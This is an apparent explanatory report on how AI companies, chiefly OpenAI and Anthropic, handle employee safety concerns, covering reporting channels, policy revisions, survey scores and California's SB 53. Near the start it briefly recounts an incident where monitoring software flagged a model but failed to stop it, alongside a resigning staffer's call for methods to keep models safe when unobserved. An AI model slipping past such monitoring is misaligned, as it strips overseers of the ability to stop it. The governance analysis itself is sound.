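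Robinson did not accuse his colleagues of breaking those rules. He called them smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and fixing the problems it finds "guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures grow as the systems become more capable.

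Robinson supported this with the Hugging Face breach and a later failure. In the second case, according to the Chinese account, monitoring software raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours afterwards. These details make the essay easier to assess than most resignation letters, because an outside evaluator with access to the records could check the times and ask why the shutdown was not automatic.

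Robinson wanted AI developers to run more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. He also wanted new scientific methods for keeping models safe when nobody is watching them, before anyone builds much stronger ones. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he did not think new laws and regulations would be enough. An investigator looking for a breach could do little about such requests, but a board could hire experienced safety engineers or slow the launch schedule.

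OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. That same week it had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed its own safety tests. The decision is evidence that launches did not always take priority over safety, but one cancellation after a summer of embarrassing incidents does not show that the company's culture had changed.

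Other warnings were much broader. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee and former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%. Jacob Coxon made a similar prediction on leaving Anthropic in September. Such estimates are even harder to check than the tester's 1 in 200, and a company cannot use them to decide which model to hold back.

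## Anthropic and other developers: channels for breaches of policy

The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted companies to hear any concern about risk. Anthropic's best-known reporting channel is much narrower. It is for reports that the company has departed from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). When Anthropic mentioned this channel publicly in 2024, a commenter on an online forum asked where employees could take a wider concern, such as a model that could threaten national or global security, and whether they could report anonymously to governments. Anthropic's later publications partly answer these questions.

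### The noncompliance policy

Anthropic released its RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy in December 2025, 14 months after OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, welcomed the release but called the policy partial. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers suspected breaches of the RSP and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not made public. A second version followed in February 2026, the same month Anthropic rewrote the RSP. Anthropic's RSP page still linked to that version in early December.

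Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members. Research partners and outside testing organisations also seem able to use the channel, though AIWI could not establish how far the coverage extends. People who want to stay anonymous report through NAVEX, a commercial hotline service.

Staff can also raise concerns informally. In another 2024 forum discussion, an Anthropic employee wrote that in practice they would just post in whichever Slack channel seemed most appropriate. This suits a judgment about risk, because nobody has to identify a broken rule before posting, and a colleague might reply within the hour. But Anthropic's duties to investigate and keep a record apply to reports of potential noncompliance, and a Slack post can go unanswered.

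Anthropic has widened the choice of recipient over time. In May 2025, it committed to a process for notifying the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously. Under the December 2025 policy, reports went to that officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), or to the company's president if they concerned the officer's behaviour. The current RSP adds a second executive and, for complaints about the officer, a board member. That board member could also be an executive, so the policy does not guarantee that someone outside management will read the complaint. None of the four revisions since February lists a change to these terms.

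Anthropic says the officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer's reading of a vague phrase in the RSP is therefore the official one, even if an employee thinks the company has misread it. The employee can take the report to the other executive, but the RSP does not give that executive the power to overrule the officer.

The board receives a quarterly update on reports of potential noncompliance, whether or not the company has substantiated them. If the company substantiates a report and finds that it involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. Finding A, the tester's estimate of a 1 in 200 chance of a biological attack, concerns a material risk but involves no breach to substantiate, so the company would not have to notify the board promptly. If the company accepted the finding as a report, the board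 would learn of it in the next quarterly update, on the same schedule as minor or unsubstantiated reports, when the model could already have been public for weeks.

Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation if they report noncompliance. It also describes raising an RSP concern internally as legally protected activity, although AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic meant. The policy refers to "potential violations of law" when it discusses reports to outside authorities, and the tester does not suspect a violation of law.

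One of Anthropic's commitments does cover judgments about risk when no policy has been breached. The company will not use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. Confidentiality still applies, as it did for OpenAI's former staff, so the tester might have to criticise the release without citing the test results.

### Anthropic's other routes

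Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, lists two channels besides the anonymous one: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of the company's services, and a general forum where staff can share concerns and suggest safety improvements. A broader policy covers breaches of law, company policies or standards. Under the RSP, Anthropic also asks staff for criticism of its Risk Reports before approving them. The company does not present this procedure as a reporting channel, but it could work as one.

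| Route | Could it take finding A? | What the company commits to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous RSP channel | Only if the tester alleges a breach of the RSP | Investigate, record the findings and update the board |
| Broader policy on breaches | Only if the release breaks a law, policy or standard | Not public when AIWI reviewed the system in December 2025 |
| Emergency system | Probably not before the release | Respond to incidents |
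| General forum | Yes | No published duty to investigate or reply |
| Feedback on Risk Reports | Yes, if a report is in preparation | Pass the feedback to the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust |

The general forum is the obvious place to report finding A. Anthropic refers to confidentiality protections across its channels, so that staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. But a forum for suggestions gives the tester no right to an answer, and the people responsible for the release would break no published rule if they read the post and did nothing.

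The feedback procedure has more force because it can bring a written disagreement about risk to people who can question the executives, even if nobody has broken a rule. Anthropic asks for comments on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, so the tester could argue that a report underestimates the chance of a biological attack. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the comments before they decide whether the assessment is adequate. They must then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

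Risk Reports, however, appear every three to six months, so a new model may be released between two of them. The board and the Trust normally see the feedback after the executives have decided. The promise to protect reporters from retaliation appears in the clause on noncompliance, not in the one on feedback.

Fewer employees may now be able to contribute informed criticism. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the others receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. This caution is reasonable, since a leaked report could help an attacker. But Anthropic says the information it withholds may be material to the risk assessment, and employees who cannot see it may not know there is anything to question.

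Staff also need to know which framework a concern falls under. Since December 2025 Anthropic has had a second one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. It covers some subjects for which the RSP has no threshold, such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An employee who thinks the company skipped a cyberattack test required by the compliance framework would be reporting a violation, but the RSP channel may not cover it. Finding B, the bombing risk, is not among the subjects listed in either framework.

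### When the company rewrites the framework

A channel for breaches of the RSP covers whatever the RSP currently requires. In its summary of the October 2024 version, Anthropic described a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In January 2026, an employee who thought a model's safeguards were inadequate could have reported a breach of that commitment.

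Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. An employee with the same opinion in March would have needed to find a narrower promise the company had broken, such as its promise to delay when no competitor is close behind. Otherwise, the employee would have had only a risk judgment.

The practical loss may be smaller than it looks, because under the older versions Anthropic decided which safeguards a model required and whether they were adequate. An investigator could have closed the January report by citing the company's own finding that the safeguards were adequate. Still, the employee would have been entitled to an investigation, and the investigator would have had to look at the safeguards.

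The rewrite also created new things to report. One commenter, defending it in an online discussion, argued that updating a policy is completely different from violating it. The commenter's examples of serious violations included knowingly misleading content in a Risk Report, hiding too much from outside reviewers, and going ahead without the approval of the board and the Trust because competitors pose similar risks. Prohibiting these helps protect against dishonesty and careless procedure, but a company could avoid them all and still release the tester's model.

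The commenter was right that a company does not breach its policy by changing it. A developer that could never revise its rules would have to keep the ones it had found to be mistaken, and Anthropic publishes a list of its changes. But the outside experts who graded AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) complained of a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic restore its earlier commitments on pausing. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

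Later revisions have had similar but smaller effects. A company can reach the RSP's threshold for automated research partly by doubling the rate of AI progress. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, ninefold progress a year would become roughly 81-fold (9 × 9).

Suppose progress used to be ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold without AI tools, but the tools have kept it at ninefold. AI has doubled the rate compared with what would otherwise have happened, since one year at ninefold equals two years at threefold (3 × 3 = 9), but progress is no faster than before. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that it would not count this as crossing the threshold. Before then, an employee could have argued that it did and that the company was ignoring the resulting duties, but since July the employee can argue only that the threshold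 is in the wrong place.

Even a well-defined threshold leaves room for dispute. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US securities regulators on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated one day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the first judgment concerns the company's direction and the second concerns a single model. An employee who believed that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold could file a report alleging that Anthropic was failing to apply the rules for highly capable models. An investigator would have to decide what the model can do before settling the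 report.

### The Future of Life Institute's survey

Anthropic's noncompliance policy would be typical of the industry if most developers accepted only reports of breaches. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed companies about this for the edition of its index that *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced on December 2, 2025. Companies could tick each type of concern that their whistleblowing policy explicitly covered, and one option was "credible safety concerns that may not violate specific policies".

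| Type of concern | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Violations of the company's public safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Credible safety concerns that may break no policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pressure to compromise safety or suppress concerns | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misleading statements about AI capabilities | Yes | Yes | No | No |

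Three of the four companies that answered the whistleblowing questions therefore claimed to accept risk judgments, and xAI was the exception. The index assessed eight companies in all, but Z.ai, a Chinese developer, skipped those questions, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not take part. Meta was the only American company to refuse, as Fortune (2025) reported. Depending on the policies of the four companies that did not answer, between one and five of the eight failed to cover risk judgments. The survey cannot show what most developers do, but some of the largest say they accept reports about more than breaches.

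The companies supplied these answers themselves, and Anthropic's shows why they need checking. Anthropic ticked all five boxes shortly before publishing a policy that covers only breaches of the RSP. Its answer could still be accurate if it was counting its unpublished policies or the general forum. But an employee relying on that answer would need to know which document protects them, and the published policy does not protect someone who reports finding A. Anthropic also answered that it broadly protects disclosures to outsiders, including when there is an imminent risk of serious harm. Its published wording is narrower and refers to potential violations of law. OpenAI has a separate process for AI safety concerns, so its claim is easier to check.

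xAI, by contrast, has described broader protection in public than it did to the Institute. It told the Institute that its policy covered only violations of law, yet it has publicly stated that employees can raise "imminent threats to public safety" with government agencies, according to a companion summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Such a threat need not break a law. Even so, the tester might struggle to use this protection, because a 1 in 200 chance of an attack at some unknown date is hard to call imminent.

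All four companies answered that they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, even if they are not certain. This should protect an employee who suspects a breach and turns out to be wrong, but it is less clear that it would help the tester, who is certain there has been no breach. If a policy covers only violations, an employee who mistakenly alleges one could be safer than one who describes the situation accurately.

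The companies also handled reports differently. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that employees may go to senior leaders and to regulators if it misses those deadlines. OpenAI and xAI had no specific timelines. Google DeepMind also claimed to have AI experts in its whistleblowing function, which matters for finding A because somebody has to judge whether 1 in 200 is plausible. But the release would often come before the 90 days were up, unless the company agreed to delay it.

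None of the four developers reported that its policy included concrete remedies for people who suffer retaliation, such as compensation or getting their job back. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had defined penalties for those who retaliate, which may deter retaliation but do not replace a victim's lost pay.

These answers describe the companies' policies in late 2025. For the July 2026 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai responded, but xAI and the French developer Mistral did not. The Future of Life Institute called Meta's scores for policy quality reasonable but said the company undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Employees who have watched their employer pursue one critic may put little trust in a promise of protection, even in a well-written policy.

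### What companies have published

Outsiders can check survey answers only against documents they can read, and by the end of 2025 few were available.

| Company | What it had published | Position as of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its policy on raising concerns, released in October 2024 | December 2025 |
| Anthropic | Its policy on RSP noncompliance, but not its other reporting policies | December 2025 |
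| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, with reporting channels and a promise of no retaliation | November 2025 |
| Meta | A code of conduct that refers to a whistleblower policy outsiders could not obtain, and a link to a hotline | November 2025 |
| xAI | A short statement about raising imminent threats with government agencies | November 2025 |
| Mistral | No full policy | December 2025 |

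The Institute found no public whistleblower policy at the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Alibaba's code of ethics did describe a procedure for reporting violations of the law, the code or related company policies to a compliance officer.

AIWI began its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. Its campaign page, *AI Companies*, argues that companies lose little by releasing the policies, which contain procedures rather than trade secrets, and that outsiders can then point out gaps. Anthropic's case supports this, since AIWI identified the policy's narrow scope and unclear legal basis as soon as it could read the text. One drawback is that companies may draft more cautiously when they expect lawyers and journalists to hold them to every word.

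AIWI also wants companies to publish results, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, complaints of retaliation, and how many people left after reporting. It found that no major AI company did so. Anthropic has committed to monitoring and reviewing compliance with its policy, and it once informally shared some figures on the use of its channel with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The most informative figure for risk judgments would be the number of reports that investigators closed because nobody had broken a rule. A large number would suggest that staff were using the channel to raise dangers it was not designed to handle.

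The evidence that internal channels work comes mainly from other industries. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. The internal channels may have helped, or well-run firms may both encourage reporting and avoid legal trouble. Fines and lawsuits also measure violations, so a company that ignored every warning about a lawful danger could still have few of either.

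### What staff know about their channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies, and found that a large share did not know about or understand their employer's whistleblowing system. One respondent to its anonymous survey said they felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures. Another expected an official report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI's campaign page gives no percentages or sample size, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group may distrust their employers more than their colleagues do. The interviews therefore don't establish how many insiders lack this basic information.

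Employees' caution has some support in figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays awards to people who report financial misconduct. AIWI reports that about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had the people involved in 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. These percentages describe different groups, so they don't show how likely retaliation is for someone who reports internally. Part of the pattern is also to be expected, because a company can retaliate against a whistleblower only if it suspects who they are.

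Even looking for information can feel risky. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when an employee took the training on internal whistleblowing. If the tester's company did this, publishing the policy online would at least let the tester read it without their manager finding out.

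## OpenAI's separate process for AI safety concerns

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has published a procedure for employees who think a model is dangerous but do not claim that anyone has broken a rule. The procedure dates from January 12, 2026, when OpenAI replaced its three-page policy, released in October 2024, with a 13-page one. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still listed the January version as current.

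### The change of scope

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) listed AI safety as a reportable matter alongside others such as fraud, leaks and harassment. The AI safety entry covered only violations of laws, regulations or company policies on developing, testing or using AI safely. Employees could also object to a "business or policy" choice, such as a product launch, but those objections went to the team that managed the subject. For the tester in the earlier example, that could have been the team that had just approved the release.

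In 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns that might not violate any policy. Staff could raise such concerns under the 2024 text, which was in force at the time, and OpenAI promised to review everything they raised. But the text did not mention safety concerns of that kind, so "explicitly" overstated what it said.

The claim is much easier to defend now. In OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company added a category called "AI Safety Concerns". It defines one as any good-faith concern that something the company makes or offers "could pose a risk of harm" to customers, outsiders or society. Its examples include:

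- gaps in alignment work, launch procedures or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- insufficient mitigations for known risks
- new risks from new model capabilities
- unsafe, biased or misleading outputs that could cause harm
- noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework

Like the definition William Saunders gave for the 2024 letter, this one sets no minimum severity. It covers both a 1 in 200 chance of a biological attack and a chatbot's bad medical advice.

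OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed". The tester therefore needs only a reasonable belief that the estimate of 1 in 200 deserves more attention, and does not have to allege a breach or show that the estimate is correct. At least on paper, this wording removes the advantage that employees who allege a breach have under a policy limited to violations.

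The revision may also have weakened OpenAI's response to some reports of violations. Under the 2024 policy, any breach of a company policy on AI safety counted as misconduct, which OpenAI promised to investigate. The 2026 examples of misconduct include only "intentional violations" of such policies. If a team forgets to run a test that the Preparedness Framework requires, a report about it now seems to belong in the safety process, which involves no formal investigation.

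OpenAI could still choose to investigate, because its general definition of misconduct includes violations of company policy. An employee could also point to the Preparedness Framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, the framework commits OpenAI to track and investigate every report of a potential violation and to take proportionate corrective action.

### The two procedures

The Compliance team coordinates both procedures and manages the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports at any hour. OpenAI (2026) dates the hotline to April 2024, shortly before the public dispute over the company's exit agreements. The company says it cannot use the hotline's metadata to identify callers, but can exchange messages with people who remain anonymous.

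| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to report | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Ordinary working discussions, Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Who reviews it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
| Deadlines | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, as a target; an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | None stated |
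| What they decide | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding, or have decided, with sufficient information |
| Who may be told | HR and the appropriate manager; in serious cases, the board's Audit Committee | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |
| How it closes | The reporter learns the outcome, within legal and privacy limits; in some cases OpenAI checks for retaliation 30 to 45 days later | Compliance tells the reporter that the review has ended, and shares the outcome "to the extent appropriate" |

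The Safety Advisory Group is an internal body that examines evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. The Safety and Security Committee consists of board members.

The Future of Life Institute and AIWI credited OpenAI for its deadlines. The Institute gave it full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months. But OpenAI set out those deadlines in its description of misconduct cases. It may also apply them to safety concerns, and it gives Compliance the job of helping to ensure "timely consideration". Still, the tester could not point to a date by which the company had promised to reply.

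Deadlines arguably matter more for safety concerns than for reports of fraud. An investigator who takes six weeks to uncover a fraud may still recover the money, but a warning about a release ten days away may be useless after six weeks.

The check for conflicts of interest also appears only in the misconduct procedure. Nothing in the safety procedure prevents Compliance from consulting an expert who argued for the release. That expert may know the model best, so it would be unwise to ban consulting them, but the tester would have good reason to want a second expert.

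### What the safety review can decide

OpenAI says the review is meant to find out whether the right decision makers have "sufficient information", and to inform or escalate as necessary. Compliance and its experts may send the concern to more senior people. They may also conclude that the concern involves a business or policy decision that the company has made, or is making, with the appropriate people involved. OpenAI adds that the process is "not considered a formal investigation".

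This improves on checking only for a breach. If the tester's manager had kept the 1 in 200 estimate out of the launch papers, an investigator looking for a violation might find every required document in place. But the safety review should discover that the executives had never seen the estimate.

The review is much less help to a tester whose estimate the executives have read and rejected. Compliance can find that the right people had the information they needed and close the case without judging the danger. The tester may fully agree with that finding and still think the release will kill people.

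AIWI advises insiders to consider how likely senior management is to be unaware of the problem, and whether a report would fit leaders' commercial objectives. Those questions are a good guide to whether a report will succeed in OpenAI's process. It has a good chance if it tells executives something new that they can act on cheaply, but a poor one if it repeats a known objection to a profitable launch.

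The Tumbler Ridge case would have been a difficult test of the new policy, but OpenAI's staff debated the shooter's account in June 2025, when the old one applied. Under the new policy, a reviewer who thought police should be alerted could have described the failure to do so as an inadequate mitigation of a danger to third parties. But about a dozen people had already discussed the account, so Compliance might have found that the right people had made the decision.

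The reviewer's best reply would have been that OpenAI lacked sufficient information, since it presumably did not know about the earlier police visits to the shooter's home. If Compliance had taken this reply seriously, it would have had a reason to recommend contacting the police. Much therefore depends on whether "sufficient" means everything the company already has or everything it could reasonably find out.

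### Findings A and B in the safety process

If the tester works at OpenAI, the policy covers both finding A (the biological attack) and finding B (the bombing), because both are concerns about misuse that could harm third parties.

The tester would normally start by raising safety concerns in meetings about the launch. OpenAI says such concerns are "often best raised" this way, and asks staff to escalate any that discussion isn't resolving. Staff may also go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. The hotline would hide the tester's name, but a colleague who had heard the same argument in a meeting could probably guess who had called.

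Compliance would then choose which experts to consult. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the people who handle reports can hire outside experts without management's approval. They could ask an independent biologist whether 1 in 200 is plausible, though the policy does not require them to. The tester could also get some outside help through Third Opinion, an AIWI service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

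From here, the two findings would probably be handled differently. For finding A, there should already be a decision to examine. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, covers biological weapons. OpenAI assesses such risks before deployment, considering both the scale and the probability of harm. If it judges the remaining risk acceptable, it documents why, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

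Compliance could compare that document with the tester's report. If the document omitted the tester's evidence, Compliance could send the evidence to the Safety Advisory Group, which might change its advice. If the document already discussed the estimate and explained why the company preferred a lower one, Compliance would probably close the case. Escalating it would achieve little, because the Safety Advisory Group would already have considered the same evidence.

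There may be no such document for Finding B. The framework covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refers to incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A bombing with conventional explosives that kills 20 people is outside those categories and below those thresholds. Perhaps nobody senior has considered the risk. If so, Compliance could hardly conclude that the right people had made the decision with enough information.

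The tester might therefore make more progress with finding B than with finding A, although each carries one expected death. That would be strange but useful, since a new review can do the most good where nobody has looked before. It is less clear who would do that review. Compliance might send finding B to the team that writes rules for users, and that team might reply that the model already refuses most requests about explosives.

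The policy does not delay a release while Compliance reviews either finding, so the model could already be public by the time the tester learns that the review has ended.

A different procedure is available if something then goes wrong. The Frontier Governance Framework lists escalation by employees as one way OpenAI may detect a safety incident. Response teams investigate incidents, identify their root causes and contain them where necessary. If the tester later found users getting working instructions for a weapon, OpenAI would have a much firmer duty to investigate than it had when the tester only predicted it.

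### The case for an informal review

OpenAI relies on ordinary discussion on the grounds that evaluating a safety concern can be "a high context endeavor". The people who built and tested a model know what the test results mean, what safeguards it will have and what has already been tried. A compliance officer who is very good at spotting false expense claims may not know whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

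An informal review also does not put the manager who approved a release under investigation, which may make it easier for employees to question a colleague's judgment. Informal review probably helps OpenAI keep its definition of a safety concern broad, because a company that had to formally investigate every claim that a product "could pose a risk of harm" would soon look for ways to narrow the claims it accepted.

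OpenAI also warns that good-faith disagreement means some employees will not be completely satisfied. It asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether the people responsible had good intentions, reasoned soundly and debated the matter properly. If they did, OpenAI writes, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

This is sensible advice for most disagreements at work, because a company that reopened every contested launch would release very little. But well-meaning people can debate a risk thoroughly and still underestimate it. An employee with finding A might accept that the executives had met all three conditions and decide not to escalate, even though the finding concerns the lives of people who had no part in the debate.

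These arguments are good reasons not to use a formal investigation, but weaker reasons for offering no appeal. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that the policy does not mention appeals, or any direct path to the Safety and Security Committee for employees who disagree with an outcome. An appeal could be as informal as the original review, and the committee could hear from the same experts.

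The evidence partly conflicts on whether employees can take concerns to the board. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that whistleblowers could submit reports to a board member or board committee, and the Institute gave it full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about executives. The published policy lists no such channel. Under its safety procedure, Compliance and its experts decide whether to send a concern to the committee. An employee could still write to a board member directly, but Leopold Aschenbrenner says that before the policy existed, OpenAI reprimanded him for doing so.

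Reaching the committee could make a difference because, according to an update that OpenAI (2025) prepared for an AI summit in Paris, it can delay a release until OpenAI has resolved the safety concerns. Its members may also have to ignore some considerations that weigh on executives. When OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from it. One requires the new corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has scrutinised the restructuring, considers this concession the most important. If Compliance closes the case, the tester's concern never reaches the directors bound by that requirement.

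Direct access would take up directors' time. If staff escalated 300 safety concerns a year and a director spent three hours on each, the total would be 900 hours, or about half a working year. If only one in ten of those concerns reached a director on appeal, the total would be 90 hours, and OpenAI could reduce it further by limiting appeals to concerns about deaths or other severe harm. These numbers are hypothetical, but a company valued in the hundreds of billions of dollars could probably spare a director for two or three weeks a year.

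### AIWI's assessment

AIWI and a group of outside specialists evaluated the 2024 policy and shared their criticisms with OpenAI before the revision came out. OpenAI told them it had already begun rewriting the policy, so their influence on the revision is unclear. In a preliminary assessment on January 27, 2026, AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI called the revised policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published.

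The three critical improvements were the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety, and the commitments to communicate with people who report. AIWI said the first two only partly addressed its concerns. The count of 8 uses a loose standard, "significantly or partly", so it does not mean that OpenAI fully adopted 8 recommendations.

One of AIWI's main remaining criticisms was about independence. AIWI had objected to the legal team's conflict of interest under the old policy. Compliance now coordinates the process, but AIWI could not tell how independent it is of Legal, HR and the executives. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 3 out of 10 for having an impartial recipient, compared with 8 for Google DeepMind and 5 for Anthropic. An independent recipient is especially valuable when an employee reports a judgment about risk, because no rule would force a reluctant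 reviewer to agree with the employee.

AIWI also doubted whether employees could enforce OpenAI's promises. A company policy does not usually create legal rights unless its wording does so explicitly, and employment contracts often rule that out. OpenAI could fire the tester for raising finding A, in plain breach of its ban on retaliation, and the tester might be unable to enforce the ban in court. OpenAI might also withhold internal discussions of the report by invoking attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential.

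Even the promise not to retaliate is open to interpretation. OpenAI counts demotion, reduced responsibilities and deliberate isolation as retaliation, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who thought the tester had become obstructive could give them a poor performance review and believe it had nothing to do with the report.

Among its smaller criticisms, AIWI found no explicit commitment to several things California's SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to the person who reported. It also noted that only employees in the European Union have a written right to refuse consent before OpenAI shares their identity beyond authorised staff. The revision seems to have removed one protection. In 2024, OpenAI forbade its personnel to try to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The 2026 text replaces that ban with the assurance about metadata, which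 would not help a tester whose colleagues recognised the contents of the report.

The Future of Life Institute was less impressed than AIWI. It scored OpenAI's policy at 5.4 out of 10, slightly behind Anthropic's at 5.7 and Google DeepMind's at 5.6. These totals do not show which company would treat the tester best, partly because the Institute also counted companies' survey answers, including those about policies outsiders cannot read. It also gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes that feature of the Integrity Line. The scores for particular features are more useful, provided readers check them against the policy text.

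### Taking the concern outside OpenAI

An employee who expects little from the internal review can report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, and the company promises not to retaliate if the report is in good faith. OpenAI gives the California attorney general's hotline as one example, including for "reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues". Finding A might fit that description, but Finding B, with 20 deaths, probably would not. However, OpenAI also refers more broadly to any government body authorised to receive reports.

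This freedom does not extend to the press, as OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosures to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. In its survey response, the company claimed to protect disclosures to outsiders broadly, but its note referred only to government agencies. OpenAI also still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, citing the technology's implications for US national security.

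Reporting to an outside evaluator is also risky. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for protecting people who report AI risks to specialist safety bodies and regulators. That score seems harsh for regulators, since OpenAI's policy protects reports to government agencies, but the policy contains no similar protection for reports to independent organisations that test models. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three researchers alleged in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers, which the company denied.

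### How often staff use the process

OpenAI has not published figures on how many safety concerns its staff escalate or what happens to those concerns. In December 2025, Transformer reported that the company had not committed to releasing statistics on its channels, and the new policy does not commit it to doing so either. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI, like every other company it assessed, a score of zero for measuring how well its system works. AIWI promised a fuller evaluation of the 2026 policy but does not appear to have published it.

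The indirect evidence is weak. AIWI identified 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which AI insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. The cases come from several companies, and most of that period was before OpenAI introduced its new process. Some of these people may have tried an internal channel first. In the experience of Transformer's reporter, almost all whistleblowers who approach the media have already tried an official channel and failed.

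Even a count of escalated concerns from OpenAI would be hard to interpret. If staff escalated only five in a year, they might be resolving most problems in ordinary discussions, as the company hopes, or they might be afraid to use the process. The outcomes of the reviews would be more informative. Suppose OpenAI disclosed that staff had escalated 40 concerns, that Compliance had closed 34 because the right people had already decided, and that the other six had led to two delayed releases. Outsiders would then know that the process sometimes changes decisions. They could also ask an independent expert to read a sample of the 34 and judge whether the employees had been right about the danger.

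## California's SB 53

Employees may be unable to enforce company policies on raising concerns in court. A statute gives firmer protection, and California's matters most because most of the leading American developers are headquartered there. Since January 1, 2026, the state's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has protected some of their employees when they warn of a very large danger of a kind the law lists, even if no rule has been broken.

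### The general law on reporting violations

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. According to Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), an employer may not punish an employee for giving information to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. This protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a breach of a statute, rule or regulation. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation and those whose relatives have reported one.

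None of this helps the tester in the earlier example, whose employer has broken no law. Breaking company policy would not be enough either, unless a statute made the policy binding. The section also does not stop employers from acting against employees who breach trade secret confidentiality.

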